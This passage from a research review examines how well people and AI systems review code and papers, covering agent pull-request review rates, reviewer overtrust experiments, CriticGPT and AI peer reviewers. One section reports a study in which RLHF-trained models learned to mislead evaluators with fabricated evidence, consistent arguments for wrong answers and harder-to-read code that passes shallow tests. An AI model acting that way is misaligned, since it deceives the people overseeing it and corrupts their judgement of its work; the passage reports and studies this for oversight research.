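| *Of those reviewed:* by both | 31% | 34% | 22% |
| People took part, as a share of all pull requests | 16% | 30% | 31% |

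People left a recorded review on only 16% of all the agents' pull requests. But in projects with both agent-written and human-written changes, people took part in reviewing each kind about equally often. This comparison does not adjust for the size or difficulty of the changes.

Code with no recorded review may still have been reviewed. A maintainer, someone who helps run the project, can read a change and merge it without writing anything. The developer who gave the agent its task may also have checked the code before the agent submitted it.

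A recorded comment does not show that someone read the code closely. Duma and colleagues count "lgtm" (short for "looks good to me") as human review. They put instructions to an AI in a separate category, which makes up 26% of people's comments on agent-written changes and 2% of those on human-written ones. But someone who tells an agent to fix a mistake may have found it by reading the code.

The share of pull requests that get reviewed depends on what researchers count as review. Duma and colleagues' figure is 39%. *Not All Agents Are Equal* (Kraishan, 2026) studied the same 33,596 pull requests and found review records for between 5% and 51% of them, depending on the agent. OpenAI's Codex agent had the lowest rate and wrote nearly two thirds of the pull requests, so the overall share can't be much more than a fifth. Duma and colleagues' figure is higher presumably because they count more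 kinds of activity as review.

These pull requests date from December 2024 to July 2025, and habits seem to have changed since. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* analysed a separate GitHub sample, in which the share of merged agent-written pull requests that no person had reviewed fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% in early 2026, close to the share for human-written ones. But in 40% of the agent-written pull requests, the only person who examined the change was the developer who had started the agent. If that developer counts as an independent reviewer, agents' changes appear to get more independent review than people's changes; otherwise, they appear to get less.

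### From a heavy load to a shallow review

Many programmers think that the volume of AI-written code makes reviews worse. *3100 Opinions* mainly presents a theory of how this might happen, built with the help of a language model from a sample of 3,100 articles and Reddit discussions.

According to the theory, agents write code faster than people can review it, so reviewers begin to skim and miss more flaws. The load also tires them and lowers their motivation, which leads to more skimming. Reviewing takes time away from writing code, which many of them prefer, and this lowers their motivation further. Under the theory, polished-looking code makes reviewers less careful, while suspicion of AI makes them more careful.

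All of this is opinion. The researchers describe their theory as proposed but not validated, and note that such sources over-represent vocal early adopters and include companies promoting their products. Language models may have written some of the texts. Each step in the theory is plausible, but the writers' agreement is weak evidence for it because they may be repeating what they have read elsewhere.

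*Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) offers some data that fits the theory. It followed 400 people over about seven months, each of whom had reviewed at least ten agent-written pull requests on GitHub. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the earlier half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the later half. Comments on particular lines fell from 1.01 per review in the first tenth of people's reviews to 0.79 in the last tenth. Approval of human-written pull requests in the same projects fell over the same months, so the reviewers had not just become more lenient in general.

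The typical wait between an agent submitting a change and a person reviewing it also grew, from 3.9 hours to 13.5. Yu and colleagues suspect that reviewers had longer queues and looked at each change less closely. But the wait includes hours when nobody was reading, and the researchers measured neither the queues nor the reading time.

Better code could explain the same results, since the agents received updates during 2025 and better code would get more approvals and need fewer comments. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to cut their comments most. Yu and colleagues take this as a sign of declining effort, but it could also happen if those reviewers were seeing fewer flaws. The typical size of the changes stayed about the same, but size is a poor measure of quality.

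*3100 Opinions* reports a trend towards more human review and presents it as the opposite of this finding. Both could be true, since people may review a larger share of the agents' changes while writing less about each one.

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) found that human reviewers exchanged 11.8% more rounds of comments on agent-written code than on human-written code. The study collected 278,790 review conversations about particular pieces of code from 300 projects, but only 6,519 of them involved a person reviewing an agent's code. The extra rounds could mean that people read more closely, that the code had more problems, or that agents needed more explanation. The data also exclude changes that a reviewer approved without comment, so people could be having longer conversations about agents' code while starting fewer of them.

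### Flawed changes that maintainers merged

It is tempting to treat each merge of a flawed change as a flaw that a reviewer missed. Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues (2026), in *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests*, picked out 675 security-related pull requests by agents. They compared the code before and after each change with Semgrep, a program that searches for patterns associated with vulnerabilities. In 104 cases, the change added at least one new alert. The breakdown by agent gives these totals:

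| | Merged | Rejected | Still open |
|---|---|---|---|
| New security alert | 51 | 29 | 24 |
| No new alert | 303 | 190 | 78 |

Of the changes they had decided on, maintainers merged 64% of those with a new alert and 61% of those without. If every alert were a real flaw and every rejection a detection, the detection rate would be 36%, the false-alarm rate 39% and d′ about zero, which would suggest that reviewers could not tell flawed changes from sound ones.

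Maintainers' decisions to merge or reject the flagged changes don't reliably measure how well they detect flaws, because an alert is not a confirmed vulnerability. More than a third of the alerts were about text-matching patterns that can become very slow on certain inputs, and maintainers may reasonably have decided that some of these were harmless. Maintainers also reject sound changes for other reasons, such as missing tests or a lack of activity. They may also have merged some changes without reading them, and flaws in those changes would reflect a lack of review rather than how well people detect flaws when they look.

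Changes that programmers later undo are another indirect sign of what reviewers missed. Kraishan found signs that programmers had undone 11.5% of merged human-written pull requests within 90 days, compared with 6.1% of Codex's and 14.5% of those by Devin, another coding agent. But he searched for messages about undoing work on the file that each pull request had changed most, so some may refer to a different change. Programmers also undo changes that work, for instance when plans change, and a vulnerability that nobody has noticed gives them no reason to undo anything.

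## Do reviewers trust AI output too much?

Reviewers miss many flaws whether a person or an AI wrote the work, so missed flaws alone do not show overtrust. In the experiment that comes closest to testing for overtrust, labeling code changes as written by an AI instead of a person made no clear difference to how often programmers accepted wrong ones, though they accepted more of them when the code was complex. Most programmers in a recent survey said they trusted AI-written changes less than human-written ones. People may still approve a model's wrong answers because the answers look convincing, and one common training method can make them look more convincing.

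### Telling overtrust from difficulty

Suppose an online shop's program subtracts a discount from a price, and a reviewer comments that the price should never fall below zero. Someone proposes this revision:

```python
price = min(0, price - discount)
```

The function `min` returns the smaller of two numbers, so a £50 item with a £10 discount now costs nothing. The line should use `max`. If half of all reviewers accept the revision, they may trust its author too much or find the mistake hard to see.

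An experimenter can separate these explanations by showing all reviewers the same flawed line, telling a random half that a colleague wrote it and the other half that an AI did. The flaw is equally hard to see in both groups, so if reviewers trust AI too much, those told that an AI wrote the line should miss the flaw more often.

The experiment also needs some correct revisions, because a label can change how willing people are to accept any revision, correct or not. These invented figures show four possible results.

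| Effect of the AI label | Wrong revisions accepted, human label → AI label | Correct revisions accepted, human label → AI label |
|---|---|---|
| None | 50% → 50% | 80% → 80% |
| Reviewers become more trusting | 50% → 65% | 80% → 90% |
| Reviewers become more suspicious | 50% → 35% | 80% → 70% |
| Reviewers check better | 50% → 35% | 80% → 80% |

More trusting or more suspicious reviewers have a different threshold for reporting a flaw, but their d′, a measure of how well they distinguish flawed work from sound work, stays between 0.8 and 0.9. If they check better, d′ rises from 0.8 to 1.2.

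Reviewers who treat both labels equally can still trust AI too much if the AI is less reliable than the person. Suppose 10% of a colleague's revisions and 40% of a model's are wrong, and reviewers accept half of the wrong revisions and 80% of the correct ones, whatever the label. About 6% of the colleague's accepted revisions will be wrong, compared with 29% of the model's. These reviewers rely on the model more than they should, but the label test would miss this because it detects only the extra trust that people give to AI because it is AI.

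### One revision, two labels

*The Effect of Complexity and Provenance on Code Review Decisions* (Singh, Sovrano and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment of this kind with 385 participants. Each participant reviewed a set of code changes and accepted or rejected a proposed revision, a small edit that responds to a reviewer's comment. Sites such as GitHub let people accept a revision with a single click, and the researchers suspected that this might encourage hasty decisions, especially when the code was hard to follow.

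Each participant saw either simple or complex code, with a label that credited the revision to either a person or an AI. Only some revisions were correct, so the researchers could count acceptances of incorrect revisions ("over-compliance") separately from rejections of correct ones ("under-compliance").

Participants accepted incorrect revisions significantly more often when the code was complex. The provenance label had no statistically supported effect on their decisions. There was also no clear evidence that the effect of complexity differed between labels, and Singh and colleagues treat any such differences as exploratory.

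A null result like this is stronger evidence against a large effect than against a small one. As a rough guide, suppose half of the participants judged an incorrect revision, about 96 under each label. If about half of each group accepted it, the difference between the groups would be uncertain by about 14 percentage points in either direction, so an AI label that raised false acceptances from 45% to 55% would probably go undetected.

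The label could also have made some people more trusting and others more suspicious, with the two effects cancelling out. Reactions to a label measure what people think of AI in general. Someone who has used the same assistant for a year without trouble may trust it in a way that a label on a stranger's code does not reproduce.

### When rank matters more than AI

A larger experiment gives a better idea of how small the effect of a label may be, though it measured ratings, not missed flaws. In *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases*, Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues (2026) asked 447 software engineers at Microsoft to review the same four short pieces of code, three of which contained a total of eight planted flaws. The description said either that the author had used AI to help generate the code or that the author had not. The researchers also varied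 the author's job title, from the most junior grade to principal engineer.

The AI sentence changed ratings of the author's competence by −0.03 standard deviations, with an uncertainty range from −0.13 to +0.06. An earlier study by Gai and colleagues at a large Chinese technology company found a penalty for using AI equivalent to about −0.28 on the same scale. Butler and colleagues can therefore rule out a penalty of that size among their own participants, but not a very small one. Some participants may not have noticed the sentence, which would weaken any effect. Others did notice it, since 28 of 238 written comments on AI-labelled code mentioned AI, compared with 7 of 236 on the rest.

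Engineers did judge identical code to be better, more readable and more secure when they thought a principal engineer had written it. For these engineers, the author's rank mattered more than the use of AI. Nearly all of them (98%) used AI to write code themselves, whereas in the study by Gai and colleagues, the penalty came from reviewers who had not adopted AI.

These results don't measure how many of the eight flaws the engineers found. Neither label changed how many comments they left, but a comment can be about anything, including style. Some participants left no comments even on code with planted flaws, so partway through the study the researchers began to require at least one. The AI label described a person who had used AI as a tool, and reviewers might react differently to code that an agent wrote alone.

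Earlier studies that found an effect usually found distrust. According to Butler and colleagues, software engineers in a study from before modern language models rejected patches more often when the patches were labelled as machine-written. *Accepted with Minor Revisions* (2025) describes Fiedler and Döpke's experiments on German theses, in which evaluators preferred texts labelled as human-written to identical ones labelled as AI-generated. These studies measured preference or approval, so they can't show whether the distrust helped anyone find a flaw.

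### More time and better repairs

Knowing that AI wrote some code may help people repair it. In *A Study on Developer Behaviors for Validating and Repairing LLM-Generated Code*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2024) gave 28 people, mostly students, three small Java projects containing faulty code by GitHub Copilot. In a zoo management program, for example, Copilot gave a lion feathers. The flaws fall somewhere between planted and natural, because Copilot made them but the researchers had chosen requests that would provoke them.

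The researchers told half of the participants that Copilot had written the code and told the other half nothing about where it came from. Of the 14 people in the second group, 11 said afterwards that they had not realised an AI was involved. Everyone had 20 minutes per project to check and repair the code, and could use Copilot.

| | Told that Copilot wrote the code | Not told | p |
|---|---|---|---|
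| Flaws repaired | 57.7% | 44.6% | 0.04 |
| Uses of search and code-tracing features per task | 4.6 | 2.8 | 0.08 |
| Time spent looking steadily at the screen, seconds per task | 254 | 207 | 0.05 |
| Self-rated effort | 6.4 | 5.6 | 0.04 |
| Uses of Copilot per task | 11.2 | 6.1 | 0.09 |

The three projects contained 12 flaws. Participants in the informed group repaired about seven each, and those in the other group about five. If people trusted AI output too much, the informed group should have done worse. But Tang and colleagues compared many measures in two small groups and counted p-values up to 0.10 as partial evidence, so some of the differences they found may be due to chance. The informed group also used Copilot nearly twice as much, which may explain its better repairs more than extra vigilance does.

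The results may not carry over to ordinary review for two further reasons. All the participants knew they had to repair the code, so none of them could simply approve it. The experiment also compared telling participants that AI wrote the code with telling them nothing about who wrote it, whereas Singh and colleagues compared telling participants that AI wrote the code with telling them that a person did.

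Reviewers may also look at code for longer when they think an AI wrote it. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto and colleagues, 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four short Python files. The code came from versions of two open-source projects that people had written before tools such as Copilot came out. The researchers labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and showed the same passages to other participants without a label.

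With the label, people spent about 20 seconds instead of 15 on a complex six-line passage, and about 15 seconds (60%) longer on a 25-line one. The label made little difference for very short passages. It did not change how far people's eyes jumped between resting points. Short jumps suggest line-by-line reading and long ones suggest skimming, so Khojah and colleagues conclude that people spent more time on the labelled code without examining it more thoroughly.

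That conclusion depends on how well jumps measure thoroughness. Reading a line twice at the same pace would take longer without changing the length of the jumps, and the second reading might reveal a flaw. The label may also account for part of the extra time, because it included the request supposedly given to the AI. In interviews, 14 participants said they had used this request in their review, some by checking whether the code fulfilled it.

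The files contained planted flaws, but the researchers did not measure how many the participants found. The researchers mention an earlier study in which people who looked longer at faulty code found more bugs. The study showed a correlation, and these people may have looked longer because they had noticed something wrong.

The interviews suggest how an average could hide opposite effects. Among twelve participants reviewing labelled code, those who trusted AI more expected sound logic and checked the style, while those who trusted it less concentrated on the logic. With the shop's `min` mistake, a reviewer in the first group might correct a variable name and miss the wrong price, while one in the second group might catch the wrong price and overlook the name.

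### How training made wrong answers more convincing

People can also become worse at spotting a model's mistakes even when their beliefs about who wrote the output stay the same. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, compared the same models before and after training without telling evaluators which version had produced an answer. The models were small ones from 2023, so the error rates below do not describe current systems.

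The training method was reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. Developers collect people's ratings of a model's answers, train a second model to predict those ratings, and adjust the first model so its answers earn higher predicted ratings. If people give good ratings to answers that only look right, the training rewards the model for producing such answers.

In the reading task, 35 evaluators recruited through a freelancing site judged answers to questions about long passages. They saw the passage, two possible answers, and the model's choice with an argument for it. They had three minutes to decide, which was too short for most people to read a typical passage of well over 3,000 words. In the programming task, ten students experienced in Python had ten minutes to judge whether a program was correct, and they could write and run their own tests. Evaluators earned more for correct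 verdicts.

| Task | What the training rewarded | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading | Predicted verdicts on arguments about such passages | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading | Predicted preferences of chatbot users | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming | Passing the two simplest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The detection rate for faulty programs therefore fell from about 70% to 52%. Wen and colleagues report that false acceptances rose by 24% and 18%, but these are percentage points, and the relative increase was half or more. The figures cover only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so harder questions don't explain the rise. Evaluators approved the trained model's answers 6 to 14 percentage points more often overall, but the answers were hardly more often correct. After one kind of training, the evaluators' verdicts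 on the reading task were wrong 58.5% of the time, which is worse than a coin toss.

The researchers didn't train the programming model directly on people's ratings because no large enough collection existed. Evaluators in a pilot had written an average of 2.4 simple tests per program, so the researchers rewarded the model for passing the two simplest tests available for each problem. The model became good at passing the kind of test that people write in a hurry. Before the training, its wrong programs typically failed an evaluator's first test, but afterwards they could pass all three to five.

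The trained model's programs were also harder to read. They had more complicated branching and fewer helper functions, the short named pieces that divide a program into steps. In one example, the earlier version's mistake was in a small function called `check`, where evaluators could easily find it. The trained version used nested loops with no such divisions, so evaluators relied on tests. It passed those tests but only 27% of the full set for the problem, compared with 58% for the earlier version. The trained model also made fewer of the mistakes that the students usually looked for first, such as reading past the end of a list.

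On the reading questions, the trained model gave consistent arguments for wrong answers and supported them with made-up evidence. The earlier version also made up evidence, but it was sometimes irrelevant or nonsensical, and the arguments sometimes switched from supporting one answer to supporting the other. One evaluator accepted a wrong answer from the trained model because of its made-up statistics.

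The problem seems to lie in what the training rewarded, because wrong answers misled people far less often when the researchers rewarded a model for being correct instead. Carelessness doesn't explain the results, since the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs (558 seconds compared with 540) and wrote slightly more tests. Greater trust in AI doesn't explain them either, because the evaluators did not know which version they were judging.

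The programming result comes from only ten students. Nine made more errors after the training, but the average increase was barely statistically significant (p = 0.049). Today's models are far more capable, and rewarding a model for passing a full set of tests does less to encourage programs that pass only the simple ones. Developers may still have to rely on human approval for tasks without a full set of tests, such as judging whether a paper's argument is sound.

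### What reviewers say and what they do

Programmers generally say they are wary of AI. Rahman, Alam and colleagues surveyed 239 practitioners from 31 countries for *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), asking each matching questions about human-written and AI-written pull requests. In their answers, 64.9% initially trusted the AI-written ones less, and 61.1% wanted more evidence before approving them. If they still had doubts at the end of a review, 43.9% would block an AI-written change, compared with 19.4% for a human-written one.

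They also said they would check AI-written changes differently. More than half (55.2%) would accept their own reasoning through the critical cases as enough evidence for an AI-written change, compared with 28.5% for a human-written one. They put less weight on test coverage, which seems sensible because some programs in Wen's experiment passed the evaluators' tests but were still wrong.

*Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) reports similar answers about revisions that had passed a project's automatic tests. Respondents rated how willing they were to accept such revisions without further explanation. For every type of change, more of them rated the AI's version lower than rated it higher. The gap was largest for refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), where 146 respondents rated the AI's version lower and 21 rated it higher. But the question about AI always came second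 and specifically mentioned explanations from a person, so the study treats the differences as upper limits on the effect of AI authorship.

Such answers may not predict what reviewers do. Respondents who compare the two kinds of change can easily guess that a careful professional should be stricter with AI. In the study by Khojah and colleagues, many participants said they had examined the labelled code more thoroughly, but their eye movements showed only that they had spent longer on it. Others said they had treated all the code alike, yet they still tended to give the labelled passages some extra attention. One test manager who trusted AI said they paid little attention to labelled code unless they had time, but they too spent longer on it.

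Behaviour on GitHub also hints at some distrust. Zhong and colleagues found that programmers adopted code suggestions from human reviewers more often than those from AI agents, by 39.9 percentage points. The human suggestions may have been better, so the gap doesn't show that programmers reject good advice because it comes from an AI.

Participants in Perry's experiment tended to place too much confidence in code that an assistant wrote for them. People might do this even if they distrust AI-written changes from others, since they may think of code as their own work once they have asked for it and seen it run.

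For *Cognitive Biases in LLM-Assisted Software Development*, Zhou, Saghi and colleagues (2026) watched 14 developers, half of them students, spend an hour on their own or open-source projects while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the sessions into 2,013 actions, such as reading code or adopting a suggestion, and judged whether each action showed a cognitive bias, a habit of thought that leads people away from sound reasoning.

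They coded 56.4% of the actions that involved a language model as biased, compared with 48.8% of all actions. Since 808 of the 2,013 actions were interactions with a model, these percentages imply that about 44% of the other actions were biased. The 56.4% is described this way in the paper's introduction, but the abstract gives it as the share of biased actions that involved a model, which would make the difference larger. The introduction's wording seems more likely to be right, because it compares the figure with the rate for all actions.

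Most of these biases were not overtrust. The most common category in actions involving a model was "instant gratification", at 19.3%, while "suggester preference", which sounds closest to overtrust, accounted for 12.6%. The developers later undid or discarded some of their biased actions, most often those the researchers attributed to fixation. But a biased decision can still turn out well, and the study did not count missed flaws. The researchers also inferred bias from what people said and did, so another team might code the same sessions differently.

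### Trust, presentation or difficulty?

Difficulty has the best experimental support as a cause of missed flaws. Singh and colleagues varied complexity and measured false acceptances, so their result doesn't depend on reviewers' self-reports. But difficulty can also lead reviewers to rely on trust. A reviewer who can't follow the code may accept a revision because it is there and seems plausible, whether it comes from a colleague or a machine. The researchers expected complexity to have this effect, but we can't tell from the decisions alone whether reviewers looked hard and missed the flaw or gave up looking.

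Time pressure might make this kind of reliance more common, as it did for the pathologists who moved further towards an AI's estimates during a countdown. Asking reviewers to explain each decision would help to distinguish those who tried to follow the code from those who gave up. Reviewers who tried could describe what they thought the code did, even if they were wrong, while those who gave up could say little more than that it looked fine.

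Convincing presentation is a separate explanation for missed flaws. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* lists earlier research on overtrust separately from research on people who judge code by how readable or plausible it looks. Wen's experiment is good evidence that a model's output can become more misleading, but it does not isolate the effect of presentation, because the programs written after training differed from the earlier ones in their mistakes, their structure and the tests they passed. A better test would put the same flaw in two versions of a program, one with tidy names and a confident explanation and one without. If reviewers missed the flaw more often in the tidy version, presentation would be the cause.

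The two explanations can also lead to opposite predictions. Clear code looks more trustworthy but is easier to check, and the trained model misled the students partly by writing less clear programs. Making AI-written code more readable could therefore raise the detection rate even if it also made reviewers trust the code more.

Special trust in AI has the least support of the three. The label experiments found either no clear effect or signs of extra care, and the surveys suggest distrust. But none of these studies followed people who had come to rely on a particular tool, and the label experiments on code are weak evidence about how people review research papers.

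If a change's difficulty matters more than its source, making it smaller and simpler will probably prevent more false acceptances than labeling it as AI-written. Adding a label takes little effort, though, and may help a reviewer know which mistakes to expect. Tang's participants complained that Copilot had written the sample answers directly into one program, a mistake they would not have expected from a person.

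## Do people find more flaws when an AI reviewer helps them?

People report more problems when they start from an AI reviewer's comments, but the two main experiments had different results on whether they find more of the serious flaws. OpenAI's contractors reviewed faulty code more thoroughly with a model's critique than without one, while experienced developers in the other experiment found the same share of planted flaws either way. Both experiments used models from the GPT-4 generation. AI reviewers have since become much better at finding flaws on their own, but none of the studies cited here measured how many planted flaws people find with help from a current AI reviewer.

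### OpenAI's critic for model-written code

OpenAI trained CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4, to point out problems in code to the people who rate ChatGPT's answers for its training. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) tested it on short programs, mostly in Python. ChatGPT had written the programs, and contractors had then planted subtle bugs in them. The researchers asked the contractors to check that an AI critic missed each bug in at least one of three attempts.

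Other contractors reviewed the code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the programs and look things up, and took a median of about 50 minutes per review. Contractors then judged whether each review identified the planted bug and whether it contained trivial complaints or invented problems, without knowing whether a person or a model had written the review.

Both CriticGPT and ordinary ChatGPT found many more of the planted bugs than the contractors did. But they reported nonexistent or trivial problems much more often than the contractors did, and ChatGPT did so more often than CriticGPT. For example, on the folder task from Perry's experiment, CriticGPT correctly flagged that ChatGPT's program checked only the start of the file's path, but it added a dubious warning about opening files only for reading.

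McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons for the contractors' low detection rate. The most important is that the contractors made fewer comments. They also sometimes lacked the necessary knowledge, such as familiarity with a particular Python library, and some bugs were hard to find. The number of comments depends partly on how sure reviewers had to be before reporting a problem, since reviews that made more claims were more likely to include the planted bug but also more likely to include a false alarm.

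The contractors were typical of the people OpenAI paid to check ChatGPT's output, but they were not the best reviewers. McAleese and colleagues think some people could surely outperform the models. CriticGPT also had an advantage because it was trained mainly on the same kind of planted bugs, but this training can't explain why ordinary ChatGPT also outperformed the contractors.

The researchers tested reviewers working with CriticGPT on natural bugs, which other contractors had already caught in ChatGPT's code. These reviewers started from CriticGPT's comments and could keep, edit or delete them and add their own. Their reviews covered the serious problems much more completely than those of people working alone. The assisted reviews were about as complete as CriticGPT's own and contained fewer invented problems. The reviewers often deleted comments but added them less often, so they contributed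 more by removing false alarms than by finding bugs CriticGPT had missed.

These natural bugs were easier to find than the planted ones, because a person had already found each of them. Another test looked for flaws that people had missed, by having CriticGPT review answers that one contractor had rated flawless. Most of these answers were not code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, another contractor read the answer with the critique, and in 24% of these cases agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. Without critiques, a second contractor gave similarly low ratings to only 6% of answers that the first had rated flawless.

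The comparison favors CriticGPT because the 24% covers only answers in which it had reported a problem. If it had reported problems in a quarter of all answers, for example, that 24% would amount to 6% of all answers, the same share that people found without it.

Help from an AI critic made no significant difference when contractors judged solutions to difficult programming-contest problems. They had 20 minutes to decide which of two programs was correct and could not run either. The researchers had generated many solutions to each problem to find a correct one, and a single critique was apparently not enough to expose the bugs in the incorrect ones.

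### Looking where the AI looked

Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, tested more experienced reviewers and got a less encouraging result. Their 29 developers had an average of 11 years' programming experience and wrote 72 reviews of small Java and Python programs, in which the researchers had planted 48 issues. Most were maintainability problems, such as duplicated code or misleading documentation, and the rest were functional bugs, such as a function that converted numbers to base 8 instead of base 16.

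Developers did a third of the reviews without AI help. For another third, they started from a review by ChatGPT (GPT-4). For the rest, they started from a review that covered every planted issue. The researchers had written this last review themselves and had ChatGPT rephrase it, but they told the developers it was AI-generated.

| | No AI review | ChatGPT's review | Complete review |
|---|---|---|---|
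| Planted issues found | Median 50% | Median 50% | Usually 100% |
| Issues reported per review | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| Different lines of code that the group commented on | 484 | 371 | 407 |
| Average time | 42 minutes | 56 minutes | 57 minutes |
| Average confidence, out of 5 | 3.5 | 3.7 | 3.8 |

ChatGPT's reviews contained 42% of the planted issues on average. If developers had found half of the issues on their own, independently of which ones ChatGPT found, together they would have found about 71% (1 − 0.5 × 0.58). In fact, they found only 50%. Either ChatGPT mostly pointed out issues that the developers would have found anyway, or its review discouraged them from looking elsewhere.

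The lines that developers commented on suggest that those with an AI review did look less at the rest of the code. Each group's reviews covered a similar amount of code on average, but developers with an AI review tended to stay near the lines it mentioned, while those without AI covered more varied places.

The extra issues in the AI-assisted reviews were mostly minor. Two other developers rated the severity of issues from 1 to 3. Their ratings averaged 2.2 for the planted issues, 1.8 for the additional issues that people found on their own, and 1.6 for ChatGPT's additional issues. The two developers often differed by a point but rarely disagreed strongly.

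AI help did not save developers time, even when the review was complete, because they still had to read and check the comments. They took longer on average with AI help, but the difference could be due to chance. The experiment was also too small to rule out a useful effect on detection. By the paper's estimates, ChatGPT's review could have halved or doubled the odds of finding a planted issue.

The two experiments may disagree because CriticGPT's reviews were more complete than the contractors' own, while ChatGPT's reviews contained slightly fewer of the planted issues than Tufano's developers found alone. In both experiments, people seldom found much more than the AI had, and developers who received the complete review kept almost everything in it. An AI reviewer may therefore help people most when it finds flaws that they would have missed.

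Tufano and colleagues cite an experiment by Spadini and colleagues in which existing comments helped some of the 85 participants find particular types of bug they might otherwise have overlooked, so comments from other people don't always narrow a reviewer's attention.

Tufano and colleagues recommend that developers review the code themselves before seeing the AI's comments. This seems sensible, but their experiment did not test it. *Towards a new paradigm of scientific discovery with socialized artificial intelligence* (2026) describes a planned experiment in which 50 students will review research manuscripts and lock in their answers. Some will then receive AI feedback, while others continue alone for the same length of time. The results should show whether AI feedback helps more than extra time. They won't show whether feedback works better before or after a person's own review, because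 every student will review first.

### What AI reviewers find on their own

AI reviewers in 2026 find most of the planted errors in some tests on research papers.

| Test | Planted errors | Best detection rate | False alarms measured? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Litvak, psychology | 100 in 10 papers | 71% | No |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, astrophysics | 177 in 15 papers | 71% | Yes |
| *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, machine learning | 180 in 15 papers | 81% | Yes |

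Combining different systems can raise the detection rate considerably. In Litvak's test, the systems found between 30 and 71 errors each, but 93 together. Running the same model three times found no additional errors. Every system missed seven omissions. One was the lack of a statement that the authors had reported all their measures and exclusions, and no system flagged that some might be unreported.

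A person would have to read a lot of comments to benefit from the combined systems. The best single system made 512 comments on the ten papers, and the eleven systems in Litvak's main results together made about 3,600, or about 360 per paper. Many were probably repeats, and nobody checked which were correct.

*Auditing AI peer reviewers* measured false alarms by running the systems on copies of the papers without planted errors. For most systems, a panel of language models judged fewer than 10% of the reported problems to be clearly false. Complaints about mathematics were much less reliable. Among the leading systems, 30% of them were false for the astrophysics papers and 67% for the machine-learning papers.

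These percentages are shares of the systems' alarms, so they can't be used to calculate d′. In a more direct check, *To Err Is Human* (2025) had people examine all 316 possible mistakes that an AI checker had reported in 60 published papers. The researchers also planted 90 mistakes in other papers to measure detection.

The AI detection rates of 70% to 80% are not directly comparable with the quarter to a third of planted errors that medical reviewers found. The AI tests used different papers, which nobody gave to human reviewers, and different kinds of error, including misquoted numbers and contradictions between the abstract and the main text. They also used language models to judge whether a review had identified each error.

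Instructions also affect how many errors a reviewer finds. The medical reviewers did not know to look for planted errors, whereas the best single model in the astrophysics test received 978 lines of instructions on what to check. When the researchers asked only for a referee's report, which is closer to what a human reviewer is asked for, three leading models found 12%, 37% and 61% of the errors. At least one of the three did worse than the medical reviewers, though on different errors.

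AI reviewers of code also vary widely. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested them on natural bugs from 98 open-source projects. In its first five comments per review, the best system found 80% of the bugs that people had caught before merging the code and 64% of those that people discovered only afterwards. The original review had missed these later bugs, so the 64% suggests that AI could add a good deal to human review. However, the test did not measure false alarms, and it left out bugs that nobody has noticed yet. Performance also dropped by up to 25.5% on private company code, where reviewers more often need to know the wider project to recognise a bug.

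In *CR-Bench-v2* (2026), another test on code, the best systems found about a third of the known defects. One product, Gemini Code Assist, found 8% of them, even though 78% of its comments were useful. A team that judges an AI reviewer by whether its comments seem helpful could easily overlook how many defects it misses.

### When 45 scientists compared the reviews

Tests with planted errors leave out much of what an expert reviewer might object to. For a broader comparison, Kim, Yoon and colleagues (*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, 2026) asked 45 scientists to judge 2,960 criticisms of 82 papers from *Nature* and related journals. The criticisms came from the journals' human reviewers and from three AI reviewers, which could also open the papers' supplementary files and code. The scientists spent 469 hours deciding whether each criticism was correct, important and well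 supported.

| Reviewer | Correct criticisms | Correct, important and well supported |
|---|---|---|
| Best human reviewer of each paper | 92% | 48% |
| GPT-5.2 | 86% | 60% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 84% | 53% |
| Gemini 3.0 Pro | 82% | 50% |
| Weakest human reviewer of each paper | 79% | 36% |

The AI reviewers made more incorrect criticisms than the best human reviewer, but their correct ones were more often important. Only GPT-5.2 had a significantly higher share of criticisms that met all three standards. People could make any number of criticisms, but the AI reviewers could make at most five per paper, which may have encouraged them to leave out trivial ones. The AI criticisms also followed a distinctive format, so the scientists could probably recognize them.

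No human reviewer made about 26% of the AI's criticisms. Of these, 82% were correct, nearly the same share as for the criticisms that people also made. AI reviewers can therefore raise valid objections that human reviewers miss. But the study doesn't show what share of the papers' flaws people or AI reviewers found, because nobody had a complete list of those flaws.

Kim and colleagues also measured how often two reviewers of the same paper made the same criticism. They compared every criticism by one reviewer with every criticism by the other. The criticisms matched in 21% of pairs when both reviewers were AIs and 3% when both were people.

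These figures exaggerate the difference, because longer reviews produce many more pairs. AI reviewers made about four criticisms each, so two reviews give 16 pairs. About three of those pairs (21%) match, so roughly three of one AI reviewer's four criticisms might also appear in the other's review. Human reviewers made about nine criticisms each, so two reviews give 81 pairs. Between two and three of those (3%) match, which is roughly a quarter of one person's criticisms and in line with the 26% that Kim and colleagues measured directly. By this rough count, AI reviewers repeat each other about three times as often as people do, not seven times.

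This repetition limits what extra AI reviewers can add. One AI reviewer raised 27% of a human reviewer's criticisms, about as many as a second person did. If the three AI reviewers had been independent, they would have raised about 61% (1 − 0.73³), but they raised only 46%. Even among the human criticisms that met all three standards, the three AI reviewers raised 59%, so a journal that relied on them alone would have missed about two in five of these criticisms. Gusev and Bernal Neira describe a more extreme case from earlier research, where a panel of nine model judges was equivalent to only about two independent votes because the models made the same errors.

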